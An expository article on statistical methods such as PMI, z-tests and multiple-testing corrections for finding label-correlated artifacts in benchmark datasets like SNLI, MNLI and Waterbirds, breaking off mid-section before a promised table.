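# Statistical detection of label-correlated features in benchmark datasets

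## What a label-correlated feature is and why dataset builders look for it

A benchmark dataset is a collection of examples with known correct answers that researchers use to train or compare machine-learning models. Many of these datasets contain properties that correlate with the correct answer but are irrelevant to the task, such as a particular word, the length of a sentence, or the background of a photograph. Researchers have developed various statistical methods for finding these label-correlated features, ideally before anyone relies on a score from the data.

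The word "nobody" in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a very clear example of a label-correlated feature. SNLI consists of pairs of English sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found that 2,368 of the training pairs containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and 13 have another label. The three labels are almost equally common in SNLI, so always guessing "contradiction" is right about a third of the time overall, but more than 99% of the time for pairs containing "nobody". The word alone doesn't determine the correct label, though, because "Nobody is in the street" contradicts a premise about a crowded street and follows from a premise about an empty one.

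The skew comes from the way people wrote the sentences. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 crowdworkers captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write something false about a picture of people is to claim that nobody is there. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected habits of this kind and traced some of them to the instructions. The example in the instructions paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true alternative "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most closely tied to entailment in the finished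 corpus.

### Features, labels and artifacts

SNLI is a labelled dataset, meaning that each example comes with a label, the answer a model should produce. It has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make its outputs match the labels in the training set. Researchers use the development set to make decisions while building the model, and the test set, which is kept out of training, to measure accuracy on examples new to the model. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption within one portion, so no test premise repeats a training premise.

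Here, a feature is any property of an input that someone can check for or measure, such as its length or whether it contains the word "nobody". A feature is label-correlated if the probability of some label in the dataset varies with the feature's value. Length is label-correlated in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. A label-correlated feature is called an artifact when the correlation comes from how people made the dataset rather than from the task.

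Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artifact does not make any single example wrong. All 2,368 contradictions containing "nobody" may be valid. The problem is how unevenly the word is distributed across labels, so checking examples one at a time does not reveal it.

### Why an ordinary test set gives no warning

Builders usually split a dataset at random, so the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). This works well for detecting a model that has memorised its training data, but it can't expose artifacts, because they appear in both portions. Serrano and colleagues note that "nobody" predicts the label almost perfectly in SNLI's test set as well as in its training set.

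In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify objects by their position. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures from the same source can distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it passes such a test but fails on data with a different arrangement.

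The same thing happens in a real benchmark. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, which made inference impossible. It still labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They divided the test set into the pairs this classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong, and ran three of the strongest inference models of the time on both parts. The best model scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the "easy" part and 72.7% on the "hard" part. The overall score overstated how well the model handled inference, though some of the drop may have occurred because the hard part contains more pairs that are difficult for reasons other than artifacts.

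Label-correlated features can cause a model to fail in real use, which can be more harmful than an inflated score. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Collecting more scans in the same way would not have helped because, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, a systematic bias in collection remains in large datasets. Builders search for label-correlated features directly largely because they control the collection procedure and cannot detect a problem with it from the score on their own test set.

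### Correlation, relevance, reliance

Discussions of artifacts tend to conflate three questions: whether the feature correlates with the label in the dataset, whether it is irrelevant to the task, and whether a trained model's prediction depends on it.

Counting how often a feature appears with each label shows whether the two are correlated, and the counts for "nobody" leave no doubt. A weaker pattern could be due to chance, but the data can be used to test that too.

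Relevance is harder, and no count decides it. "Animal" goes with entailment in SNLI partly because workers copied the instructions, and partly because a dog really is an animal and a sentence that swaps the specific word for the general one really does follow. The correlation is an artifact in its strength and legitimate in its basis. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, complain that papers on "spurious" correlations usually leave unspecified what makes a correlation spurious. Their own example is "amazing" in film reviews. Someone who wants to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable should use the word, since it does occur mostly in favourable ones. Someone who wants to test whether a machine understands how language expresses approval should not let the word give the answer away. The numbers are identical in both cases, and the purpose of the dataset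 differs. (Gardner and colleagues resolve the matter by assuming that, in language understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label.)

Reliance on a feature is a property of a model, and a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee it. One reason is that a strongly correlated feature can be rare. "Nobody" appears in fewer than one in two hundred of SNLI's training pairs, so a model that ignored the word would lose very little accuracy. Testing for reliance requires examining the model's predictions, for example by comparing its accuracy on examples where the feature comes with its usual label and on examples where it does not. Serrano and colleagues made that comparison for groups of highly correlated words. They found very strong evidence of reliance in models trained on SNLI or on a set of question pairs from the website Quora. On QNLI, a dataset about whether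 a sentence answers a question, the evidence was mixed for large models pretrained on general text and overwhelming for a smaller network trained from scratch on the same QNLI data.

Detection statistics show only that a feature correlates with the label. Deciding whether the feature is an artifact requires a judgement about the task, and finding out whether a model uses it requires an experiment.

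### Five datasets that recur

Much research on detection uses the same few datasets, partly because their label-correlated features are already known, so researchers can check a new method against them.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), a successor to SNLI. It holds 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of speech and writing, including fiction, telephone conversations and government reports. The training set covers only five genres, so there are two test sets, a "matched" one from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest. Workers wrote the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions as for SNLI, and the hypotheses contain the same kind of artifact. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached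 53.9% accuracy on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against a baseline near 35%. Its accuracy barely changed on new genres, as one would expect if the clues come from the people who write the hypotheses.

CivilComments is a collection of nearly two million online comments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The label records whether a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Annotators also marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. Names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" or "muslim", appear in many abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Most researchers use the version from *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for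 data that shift between training and use. This version tracks eight identities, including male, female, Muslim, Christian and Black.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the artificial Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. According to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. Unlike the usual randomly split test set, the Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds.

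CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has an unplanned correlation between gender and hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or not, as the label and gender as the correlated feature. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Gender predicts the label much more reliably for men than for women, since only 2% of the men are blond, compared with about a quarter of the women.

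For datasets like these, researchers group examples by each combination of label and feature, such as waterbirds on land, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy suggests that the model relies on the feature. The first three rows below come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the last comes from *WILDS*. All the figures are for models from 2015 to 2019 with ordinary training.

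| Dataset | Label | Correlated feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | identity mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The gap is evidence of reliance, but much of the gap probably arose because toxic comments are a minority in CivilComments. When *WILDS* showed the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without regard to identity, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. *WILDS* also warns that annotators may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others, which would lower any model's accuracy on those comments.

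*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still evaluates on the Waterbirds and CelebA test beds, though it adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

### Fine-tuning, and benchmarks without training

Most experiments on these datasets involve fine-tuning. A developer first trains a model on a large general body of text or images, a stage called pretraining. Someone else then briefly trains it further on the labelled examples of one task. Because this second stage trains the model directly on those examples, the model can learn to predict the labels from a feature that correlates with them.

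Researchers use many benchmarks today only for testing. They give a finished language model the questions and score the answers, so the model never trains on the benchmark and cannot learn its patterns that way. Even older datasets are now used like this. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which examines what inference benchmarks can still show about large language models, uses the development and validation portions of SNLI and MNLI. A model can still have learned a similar pattern elsewhere, and Serrano and colleagues point out that even in a fine-tuned model the bias may come from pretraining. If that pattern matches an artifact in the test questions, the score rises for the wrong reason. A correlation in a test-only benchmark is therefore a reason to question what the score means, but it is weaker evidence about what the model learned.

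### What a detector takes as input

Methods for finding label-correlated features differ most in what they need as input. Some need only the data. They count how often each word occurs with each label, then compute an association score such as pointwise mutual information or test whether the imbalance could be due to chance. These methods take little compute and work before any model exists, but someone must first decide what to count, which is easy for words but much harder for the contents of a photograph.

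Other methods use a model's predictions on each training example over the course of training. An example that the model classifies correctly and confidently early on may contain an easy cue, or it may just be easy to classify.

Dataset builders can also look for label-correlated features with a second, deliberately weak model. The hypothesis-only classifier was weak because it was given only half of the input. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) limited the network instead. They reasoned that a shallow, low-capacity network can learn only surface relationships, so any example it solves may be solvable by a shortcut. Both methods pick out examples, but a person or another program has to work out what feature those examples share.

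Finally, some detectors start from the errors of a fully trained model and search for an attribute that the misclassified examples share, such as a land background in photos of waterbirds. This approach is common for images, which have no ready list of candidate features. It comes closest to measuring reliance because it starts from what the model got wrong, but it can only find features that cause errors on the examples being checked. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, the model makes no such errors and the detector misses the background.

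## Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

One way to measure how strongly a word goes with a label is to take the examples that contain the word and calculate the proportion that carry the label. This proportion is the conditional probability of the label given the word, p(label | word). In SNLI, it is 0.9945 for the word "nobody" and the label "contradiction". Many searches for label-correlated words use a closely related score, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares this proportion with the proportion expected if the word and the label were unrelated.

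### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues define the score as

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Here p(word, label) is the proportion of examples that have both the word and the label. The denominator is what that proportion would be if the two were independent. PMI is therefore zero if the word and label are independent, positive if they occur together more often than chance, and negative if they do so less often. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the pair occurs together twice as often relative to chance.

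Since p(word, label) equals p(word) × p(label | word), the frequency of the word cancels:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

For any single label, p(label) is constant, so ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by p(label | word). If all labels are equally common, the same is true across labels, as Gardner and colleagues point out for SNLI. The two rankings can differ only when the labels are unbalanced. For example, if half the examples containing a word carry a certain label, the word's PMI with that label is 2.32 bits when the label makes up 10% of the dataset and −0.26 bits when it makes up 60%.

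With three equally common labels, the highest possible score is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. "Nobody" scores 1.577 bits. A word that occurs only once in the dataset, such as a typing error in one contradiction, has p(label | word) = 1 and scores 1.585 bits, so it ranks above "nobody". A word that occurs in 100,000 examples, 36% of them contradictions, scores only 0.11 bits, even though it appears in about 2,670 more contradictions than an even split would give. The excess for "nobody" is about 1,570.

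### Smoothing and cutoffs

Sorting a vocabulary by PMI alone therefore puts a long list of one-off words at the top. One fix is smoothing, which adds a constant to every count before computing the score. Gururangan and colleagues add 100, as if each word had occurred 100 more times with each label. This changes the scores of rare words much more than those of common ones. For the word seen once, p(label | word) falls from 1 to 101/301, and its PMI falls from 1.585 bits to 0.01. "Nobody" drops only to 1.47 bits, and the word with 100,000 occurrences stays at 0.11.

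The choice of constant affects the ranking, though. Suppose one word occurs 100 times, always in contradictions, and another occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them in contradictions. The first word scores higher if the constant is 10 (1.34 bits against 1.24), but the second scores higher if it is 100 (1.05 against 0.58). Either ranking is defensible, because the constant reflects how much evidence the researcher wants before taking a high proportion seriously.

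The other fix is to ignore words below some minimum frequency. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) requires five occurrences, then takes the words that go most strongly with each label and sorts them by frequency. *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset, requires more than 50 occurrences of a two-word phrase, or bigram. Serrano and colleagues use a cutoff of 100 when they choose words to rebalance, and *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) requires more than 200 for bigrams. Gardner and colleagues call such cutoffs arbitrary and prefer a z-statistic, which accounts for both the proportion and the number of occurrences.

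The effect of a cutoff also depends on what counts as one word. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which scans hypotheses written by people and by language models in the same way, lists "tv", "TV" and "television" as separate contradiction words in its SNLI data. They occur 207, 177 and 124 times, and 81% to 83% of each word's occurrences are in contradictions. A cutoff of 200 occurrences would keep "tv" and drop the other two, although all three are the same cue and together occur 508 times.

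### Other scores on the same counts

Researchers have used several other scores, and the choice between them depends mostly on how much a word's frequency should matter. The table applies them to "nobody" and the two invented words above, assuming that exactly a third of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs are contradictions.

| | "nobody" | Word seen once | Word seen 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions / all occurrences | 2,368 / 2,381 | 1 / 1 | 36,000 / 100,000 |
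| PMI (bits) | 1.577 | 1.585 | 0.111 |
| PMI with 100 added to each count (bits) | 1.466 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| Local mutual information (millionths of a bit) | 6,788 | 3 | 7,265 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Odds ratio | 369 | infinite | 1.16 |
| Productivity | 99.5% | 100% | 36% |
| Coverage | 0.43% | 0.0002% | 18.2% |

Local mutual information (LMI) is PMI multiplied by p(word, label), so a pair scores well only if it is both strongly associated and common. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used LMI because p(label | word) favours rare phrases. They applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model should mark as supported or refuted by evidence, or as lacking enough information. The top phrases for refuted claims were "did not", "yet to" and "does not", and most of the other high scorers were also negations. However, LMI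 can favour common phrases too much. "To be" ranked above "unable to", although only 50% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". The problem is worse in the table, where the common word ranks above "nobody" despite leaning only slightly towards contradiction.

Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log p(word, label), so scores range from −1 to 1. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduced another fact-checking dataset, used it and found no strong association between the words of a claim and the verdict. A low score is only weak evidence that a word and a label are unrelated, because even "nobody" scores just 0.20. To score 1, a word would have to appear in every contradiction and nowhere else. *FEVEROUS* also reports stronger evidence. A classifier that saw only the claims reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common verdict. Schuster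 and colleagues' claim-only classifier reached 61.7% on FEVER, where the equivalent baseline was 33.3%.

The odds ratio divides the odds of a label when the word is present by the odds when it is absent. The odds of contradiction are 2,368 to 13, or about 182 to 1, for pairs with "nobody" and about 1 to 2 for the remaining pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 369. The odds ratio separates words that appear almost entirely with one label more clearly than PMI does. Going from 90% to 99% contradictions adds only 0.14 bits of PMI but multiplies the odds by 11. However, a handful of exceptions can change the odds ratio enormously, and a word with no exceptions has an infinite score. A common remedy is to add half an example to each of the four counts, which lowers the score of the word seen once to 6.

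Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measured strength and frequency separately. They studied a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

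Niven and Kao define a word's applicability as the number of items where it occurs in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the proportion of those items where the warrant containing the word is correct, and its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of items. For a dataset like SNLI, with one text to classify, applicability becomes the number of examples containing the word, and productivity becomes p(label | word). The table computes them this way.

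The strongest single-word cue Niven and Kao found was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Its PMI would be only 0.29 bits, so it would look unimportant in a list topped by words like "nobody". But someone who picked the warrant with "not" when only one warrant contained it, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 57% of the time instead of 50%. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, reached as much as 71% on the test set from the warrants alone. It must have used other cues too, especially since the productivity of "not" was just 52% in the test set. Niven and Kao also found some signal in "is", "do" and "are", and in bigrams such as "will not".

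Multiplying coverage by productivity gives a single number, which *Trawling for Trolling* (2020) calls the strength of a cue. That paper defines its scores only for words unique to one class, which excludes "nobody" because of its 13 exceptions. The product equals the proportion of examples that have both the word and the label, so without that restriction it would be large for any very common word, even one spread evenly across the labels.

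Smoothed PMI seems the most sensible of these scores for finding words to inspect by hand, because it is the only one in the table that ranks "nobody" first and the accidental word last. LMI is more useful for estimating how much a word could contribute to overall accuracy. On SNLI, answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears and guessing otherwise gains about 0.29 percentage points over guessing alone. The same rule for the very common word gains about 0.48 points.

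### What the scans found in SNLI and MNLI

Gururangan and colleagues computed smoothed PMI between words and labels in both inference datasets and found that each label had its own kind of vocabulary, consistent with the writing habits they suspected.

The five highest-scoring words for entailment in SNLI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". A worker who needs a statement that is certainly true can replace a guitar with an instrument, or an exact number of people with "at least" some smaller number. The list also included "human" and "person" further down, probably because workers removed the gender of people in the captions. In MNLI the top words were even vaguer: "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various".

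A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. Workers often supplied one with an adjective ("tall", "sad", "popular"), a superlative ("first", "favorite", "most") or a reason. "Because" appears in 4.1% of MNLI's neutral training hypotheses. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their neutral example has puppies running "to catch a stick".

Negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" scored highly for contradiction, but so did some other words, such as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and "naked", which contradicts any description of clothes. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* used a different ranking, and three of its top ten contradiction words in SNLI were also about sleep. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the frequency of "cat" among contradictions to the many photographs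 of dogs.

*Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* found that the bigram "nobody is" had odds of 222 to 1 in favour of contradiction in SNLI. The most extreme bigram in MNLI, "and never", had odds of only 8 to 1. Both datasets had fewer bigrams that pointed to entailment.

The highest-scoring words are not very common. Each of the top five for contradiction appears in 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and the highest figure in MNLI is 7.6%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different shortcuts. Removing the ten highest-scoring words would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

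The explanations are also less certain than the counts. A list of words may be consistent with a writing habit, but it can't show that the habit exists, and some of the words may be common because of the photographs. A better test is to change how people write the examples and see whether the words change.

### Comparing ways of collecting data

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, ran that experiment. They collected sets of 8,500 training examples, using sentences from Wikipedia as premises. In the baseline version, annotators wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, as they had for MNLI. In one alternative the premise was a whole paragraph. In two others the boxes already held some text for the annotators to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. (A further version had only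 two labels, so its scores are not comparable.)

The table gives the highest-scoring word in each set and the accuracy of a model that was given only the hypotheses. The final column gives the average score of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after extra training on that set. Without the extra training, RoBERTa scored 67.3.

| Collection method | Top word and label | Occurrences with label | PMI | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE |
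|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | "never", contradiction | 231 of 255 | 0.935 | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | "never", contradiction | 49 of 67 | 0.608 | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | "years", neutral | 135 of 239 | 0.461 | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | "refused", contradiction | 24 of 28 | 0.565 | 45.1% | 70.3 |

When annotators edited a copy of the premise instead of writing a hypothesis from scratch, the link between negation and contradiction almost disappeared, and no equally strong association replaced it. This supports the idea that writing from scratch leads annotators to use words like "never". The accuracies are rough because some of the validation sets may have had little more than 300 examples, which would give a standard error of nearly three percentage points. That error is far too small to explain the hypothesis-only model's drop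 from 57.9% to 40.4%. Inconsistent labels don't explain the drop either, since a model that saw both sentences lost only about two points.

Training on the cleaner data from any of the new methods gave a lower average SuperGLUE score than the baseline, both with RoBERTa and with a second pretrained model. Bowman and colleagues describe the artifacts as a tolerable side effect of the creativity annotators have when they write in an empty text box. They still think the new methods may be useful for building test sets.

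In *IndoNLI*, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) compared two groups of writers for their Indonesian inference dataset. Twenty-seven computer science students wrote one portion, and five of the paper's authors, all with at least seven years' experience in language processing, wrote another. The experts also had to cover a range of linguistic phenomena. In the students' hypotheses, 80% of the occurrences of "tidak" ("no") were in contradictions, compared with 62% in the experts'. The students' three words most strongly associated with contradiction were "tidak", "bukan" (also "no") and "apapun" ("anything"), while only one of the experts' top three was a negation.

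The best hypothesis-only model scored 59.8% on the students' test set and 46.0% on the experts'. Mahendra and colleagues note that the model was trained only on student data, so it could have missed artifacts peculiar to the experts. PMI has an advantage here because it needs no training, but smoothing lowers its scores more in the smaller of the two portions. "Banyak" ("a lot") scored 0.94 for neutral in the student data and 0.69 in the expert data. The underlying proportions were 64% and 60%, which alone would explain a difference of only about 0.1 bits.

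PMI values from different papers are even harder to compare. Recalculating from the published counts suggests that *IndoNLI* added 10 to each count and used base-2 logarithms, while Bowman and colleagues also added 10 but used natural logarithms for their three-label scores. If so, the same counts would give a score 44% higher in *IndoNLI*.

Using text that nobody wrote for the dataset also avoids the habits of writers. *FaVIQ* (2021) takes its claims from real questions, and its LMI scores are much lower than those of FEVER, where the top six bigrams for refuted claims all contain a negative expression. *AmbiFC* also derives its claims from real questions, and a classifier given only the claims reached 62.2% accuracy, barely above the 60.5% from always choosing the most common label.

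This approach can introduce a different artifact. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, found one when they paired similar sentences automatically and asked workers only to label them. They measured overlap as the number of different words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. When workers wrote hypotheses for news sentences, the average overlap was 23.5% for entailment and about 18% for the other labels. For automatically paired news sentences, it was 46.6% for entailment and no more than 23% for the others, so overlap was a much stronger clue to the label. A scan of individual words can't detect this, because overlap is a property of the pair. SNLI has a similar pattern that its word lists miss. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared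 with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

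## Testing thousands of candidate features for chance

Association scores measure how strongly a word correlates with a label, but in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, some will score high by chance. Smoothing and frequency cutoffs correct for this only roughly. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

### A test for one word

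Gardner and colleagues use a one-sided test of a proportion. They start from the hypothesis that the word carries no information, so each of its n occurrences comes with the label with probability p₀, which is 1/3 in SNLI. If the observed proportion is p̂, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far p̂ typically differs from p₀ by chance. The test is one-sided because it checks only for an excess of the label. A word that is underrepresented in contradictions will show an excess of one of the other labels.

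For "nobody", p̂ is 0.9945 and n is 2,381, so the standard error is 0.0097 and z is about 68. The typing error that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a z of 1.4. The invented word that occurs 100,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of 18. PMI ranked the typing error first and the invented word last, even though the evidence of skew is overwhelming for the invented word and almost nonexistent for the typing error.

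The formula relies on an approximation that works only for large n. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a z of 1.4, which would normally mean a probability of about 8%, but this would happen by chance a third of the time. Exact binomial probabilities are safer for rare words.

The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, which isn't quite true. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word, so two appearances in one sentence pair count twice even though they must share a label. If every pair containing a word contained it twice, z would be 41% too high. SNLI's writers produced more than 200 pairs each on average, so one person's favourite phrase can also look like many separate pieces of evidence. Very high values of z are therefore better for ranking features than for calculating exact probabilities.

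### Correcting for the number of tests

At the 1% significance level, a word passes if its z exceeds 2.33. If none of SNLI's 28,000 words were associated with a label, about 280 would still pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, which raises the threshold to z = 4.96. The chance of any false positive in the scan is then at most 1%. Counting each word's three labels as separate tests would raise the threshold only to 5.17.

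Rearranging the formula gives the smallest proportion that counts as significant for a word with n occurrences:

p̂ = p₀ + 4.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

| Occurrences of the word | Smallest significant proportion in one label |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

A word that occurs 12 or fewer times can't pass the test even if every occurrence is in a contradiction, so the test needs no separate frequency cutoff to exclude rare words that correlate with the label by chance.

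### What the test finds in SNLI

With this threshold, Gardner and colleagues found far more skewed words in SNLI than they would have with a PMI ranking. The two highest-scoring words for neutral were "for" and "to". For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" fifth. None of these words would stand out in a list sorted by PMI.

Serrano and colleagues also ranked words by z, but they left out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "to") because their frequency alone tends to give them high scores. This is reasonable for finding strong cues, but it discards words that affect many examples.

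For a fixed skew, z grows with the square root of n. A word with 10,000 occurrences, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of 5.7 and passes. In a random 24% of the dataset, the same word would have about 2,400 occurrences and a z of 2.8, and it would fail. Gardner and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated the scan on a random sample of that size and found many fewer significant words. (They also derive it from a model of how annotators' biases shape a dataset.)

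The number of significant words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. A large dataset can have thousands of significant words with tiny skews, while a small one with much stronger skews can have none. A scan should report the proportion or the odds ratio alongside z, and anyone using the scan to choose features should set a minimum for both z and the effect size.

### False discovery rates and replication

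The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. Researchers who plan to inspect the resulting list of features can often tolerate a few, so they can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is there by chance. They usually do this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

The procedure sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme under chance alone) from smallest to largest. With m tests and a target rate of 5%, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × k/m. The procedure finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts that result and every result earlier in the order. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.017 and 0.019, and the other six are above 0.2. The fourth is below its limit of 0.020, so the procedure accepts all four, including the third,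 which is above its own limit of 0.015. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but the words in a dataset are correlated in many ways. "Is" often follows "nobody", and words from the same stock phrase tend to appear together, so a single chance pattern can put several of them on the list. The three tests for one word are also linked because its proportions must add up to one, so an excess in one label forces a shortfall in at least one other. A stricter version of the procedure remains valid under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.8 for 28,000 tests. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, but it can be stricter than necessary when features overlap heavily.

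Even a valid correction for multiple testing doesn't show how many separate cues a dataset contains. "Nobody" and "nobody is" may both pass the corrected test, but they are largely the same finding.

Another safeguard is to split the dataset at random, search one part for features associated with the label, and retest those features on the other part. An association that arose by chance in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second. The second part also gives a less biased estimate of an association's strength, because searching for large associations favours those that are overestimated by chance. Artifacts pass this check because a random split leaves them in both parts.

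Researchers can sometimes avoid running multiple tests. To check whether trained models relied on label-correlated words, Serrano and colleagues pooled the examples for 100 to 150 words into a single test. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it can't show which of the words the models rely on.

### Features larger than a word

The same test works for any feature that a program can count. Gardner and colleagues also applied it to verb-preposition pairs in the English Web Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated web text. The label records whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb (as in "ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun (as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs"). Phrases with "of" after the verb "have" almost always belong to the noun. Gardner and colleagues don't consider this an artifact, because English hardly allows the alternative.

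Longer patterns are harder to test because there are so many possible combinations of words. *GrASP* (2021), a software library that searches for patterns of several words, kept only SNLI patterns with at least 75% of their matches in one label. The remaining patterns included artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues had reported. But this threshold would exclude any common pattern with a modest skew, even if the evidence for the skew were strong.

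Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, instead learned a probabilistic context-free grammar from each dataset and searched the structures it produced. Such a grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, that expand symbols into other symbols or words until they form a sentence. For sentence pairs, they used a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences from one tree. Each branch ends in a pair such as "man/woman", with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. One side can be empty, which represents an added or deleted word.

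They fitted the SNLI grammar to about 65,000 training pairs without using the labels, found the most probable tree for each pair and listed every branch that ended entirely in words. They then ranked these branches by their mutual information with the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) × log [ p(z, y) / ( p(z) × p(y) ) ]

Here z indicates whether the branch is present, y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Mutual information is PMI averaged over these combinations, including those where the branch is absent. If a word's remaining occurrences are split equally between the other two labels, "nobody" scores 0.0066 bits in SNLI, the common word 0.0005 and the typing error 0.000003. Within one dataset, mutual information gives much the same ranking as the z-statistic, and Friedman and colleagues note that the z-statistic could be used instead.

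Finally, Friedman and colleagues grouped the top branches by starting symbol and most common label. The table shows some of the groups for SNLI, with descriptions the researchers added after inspecting them.

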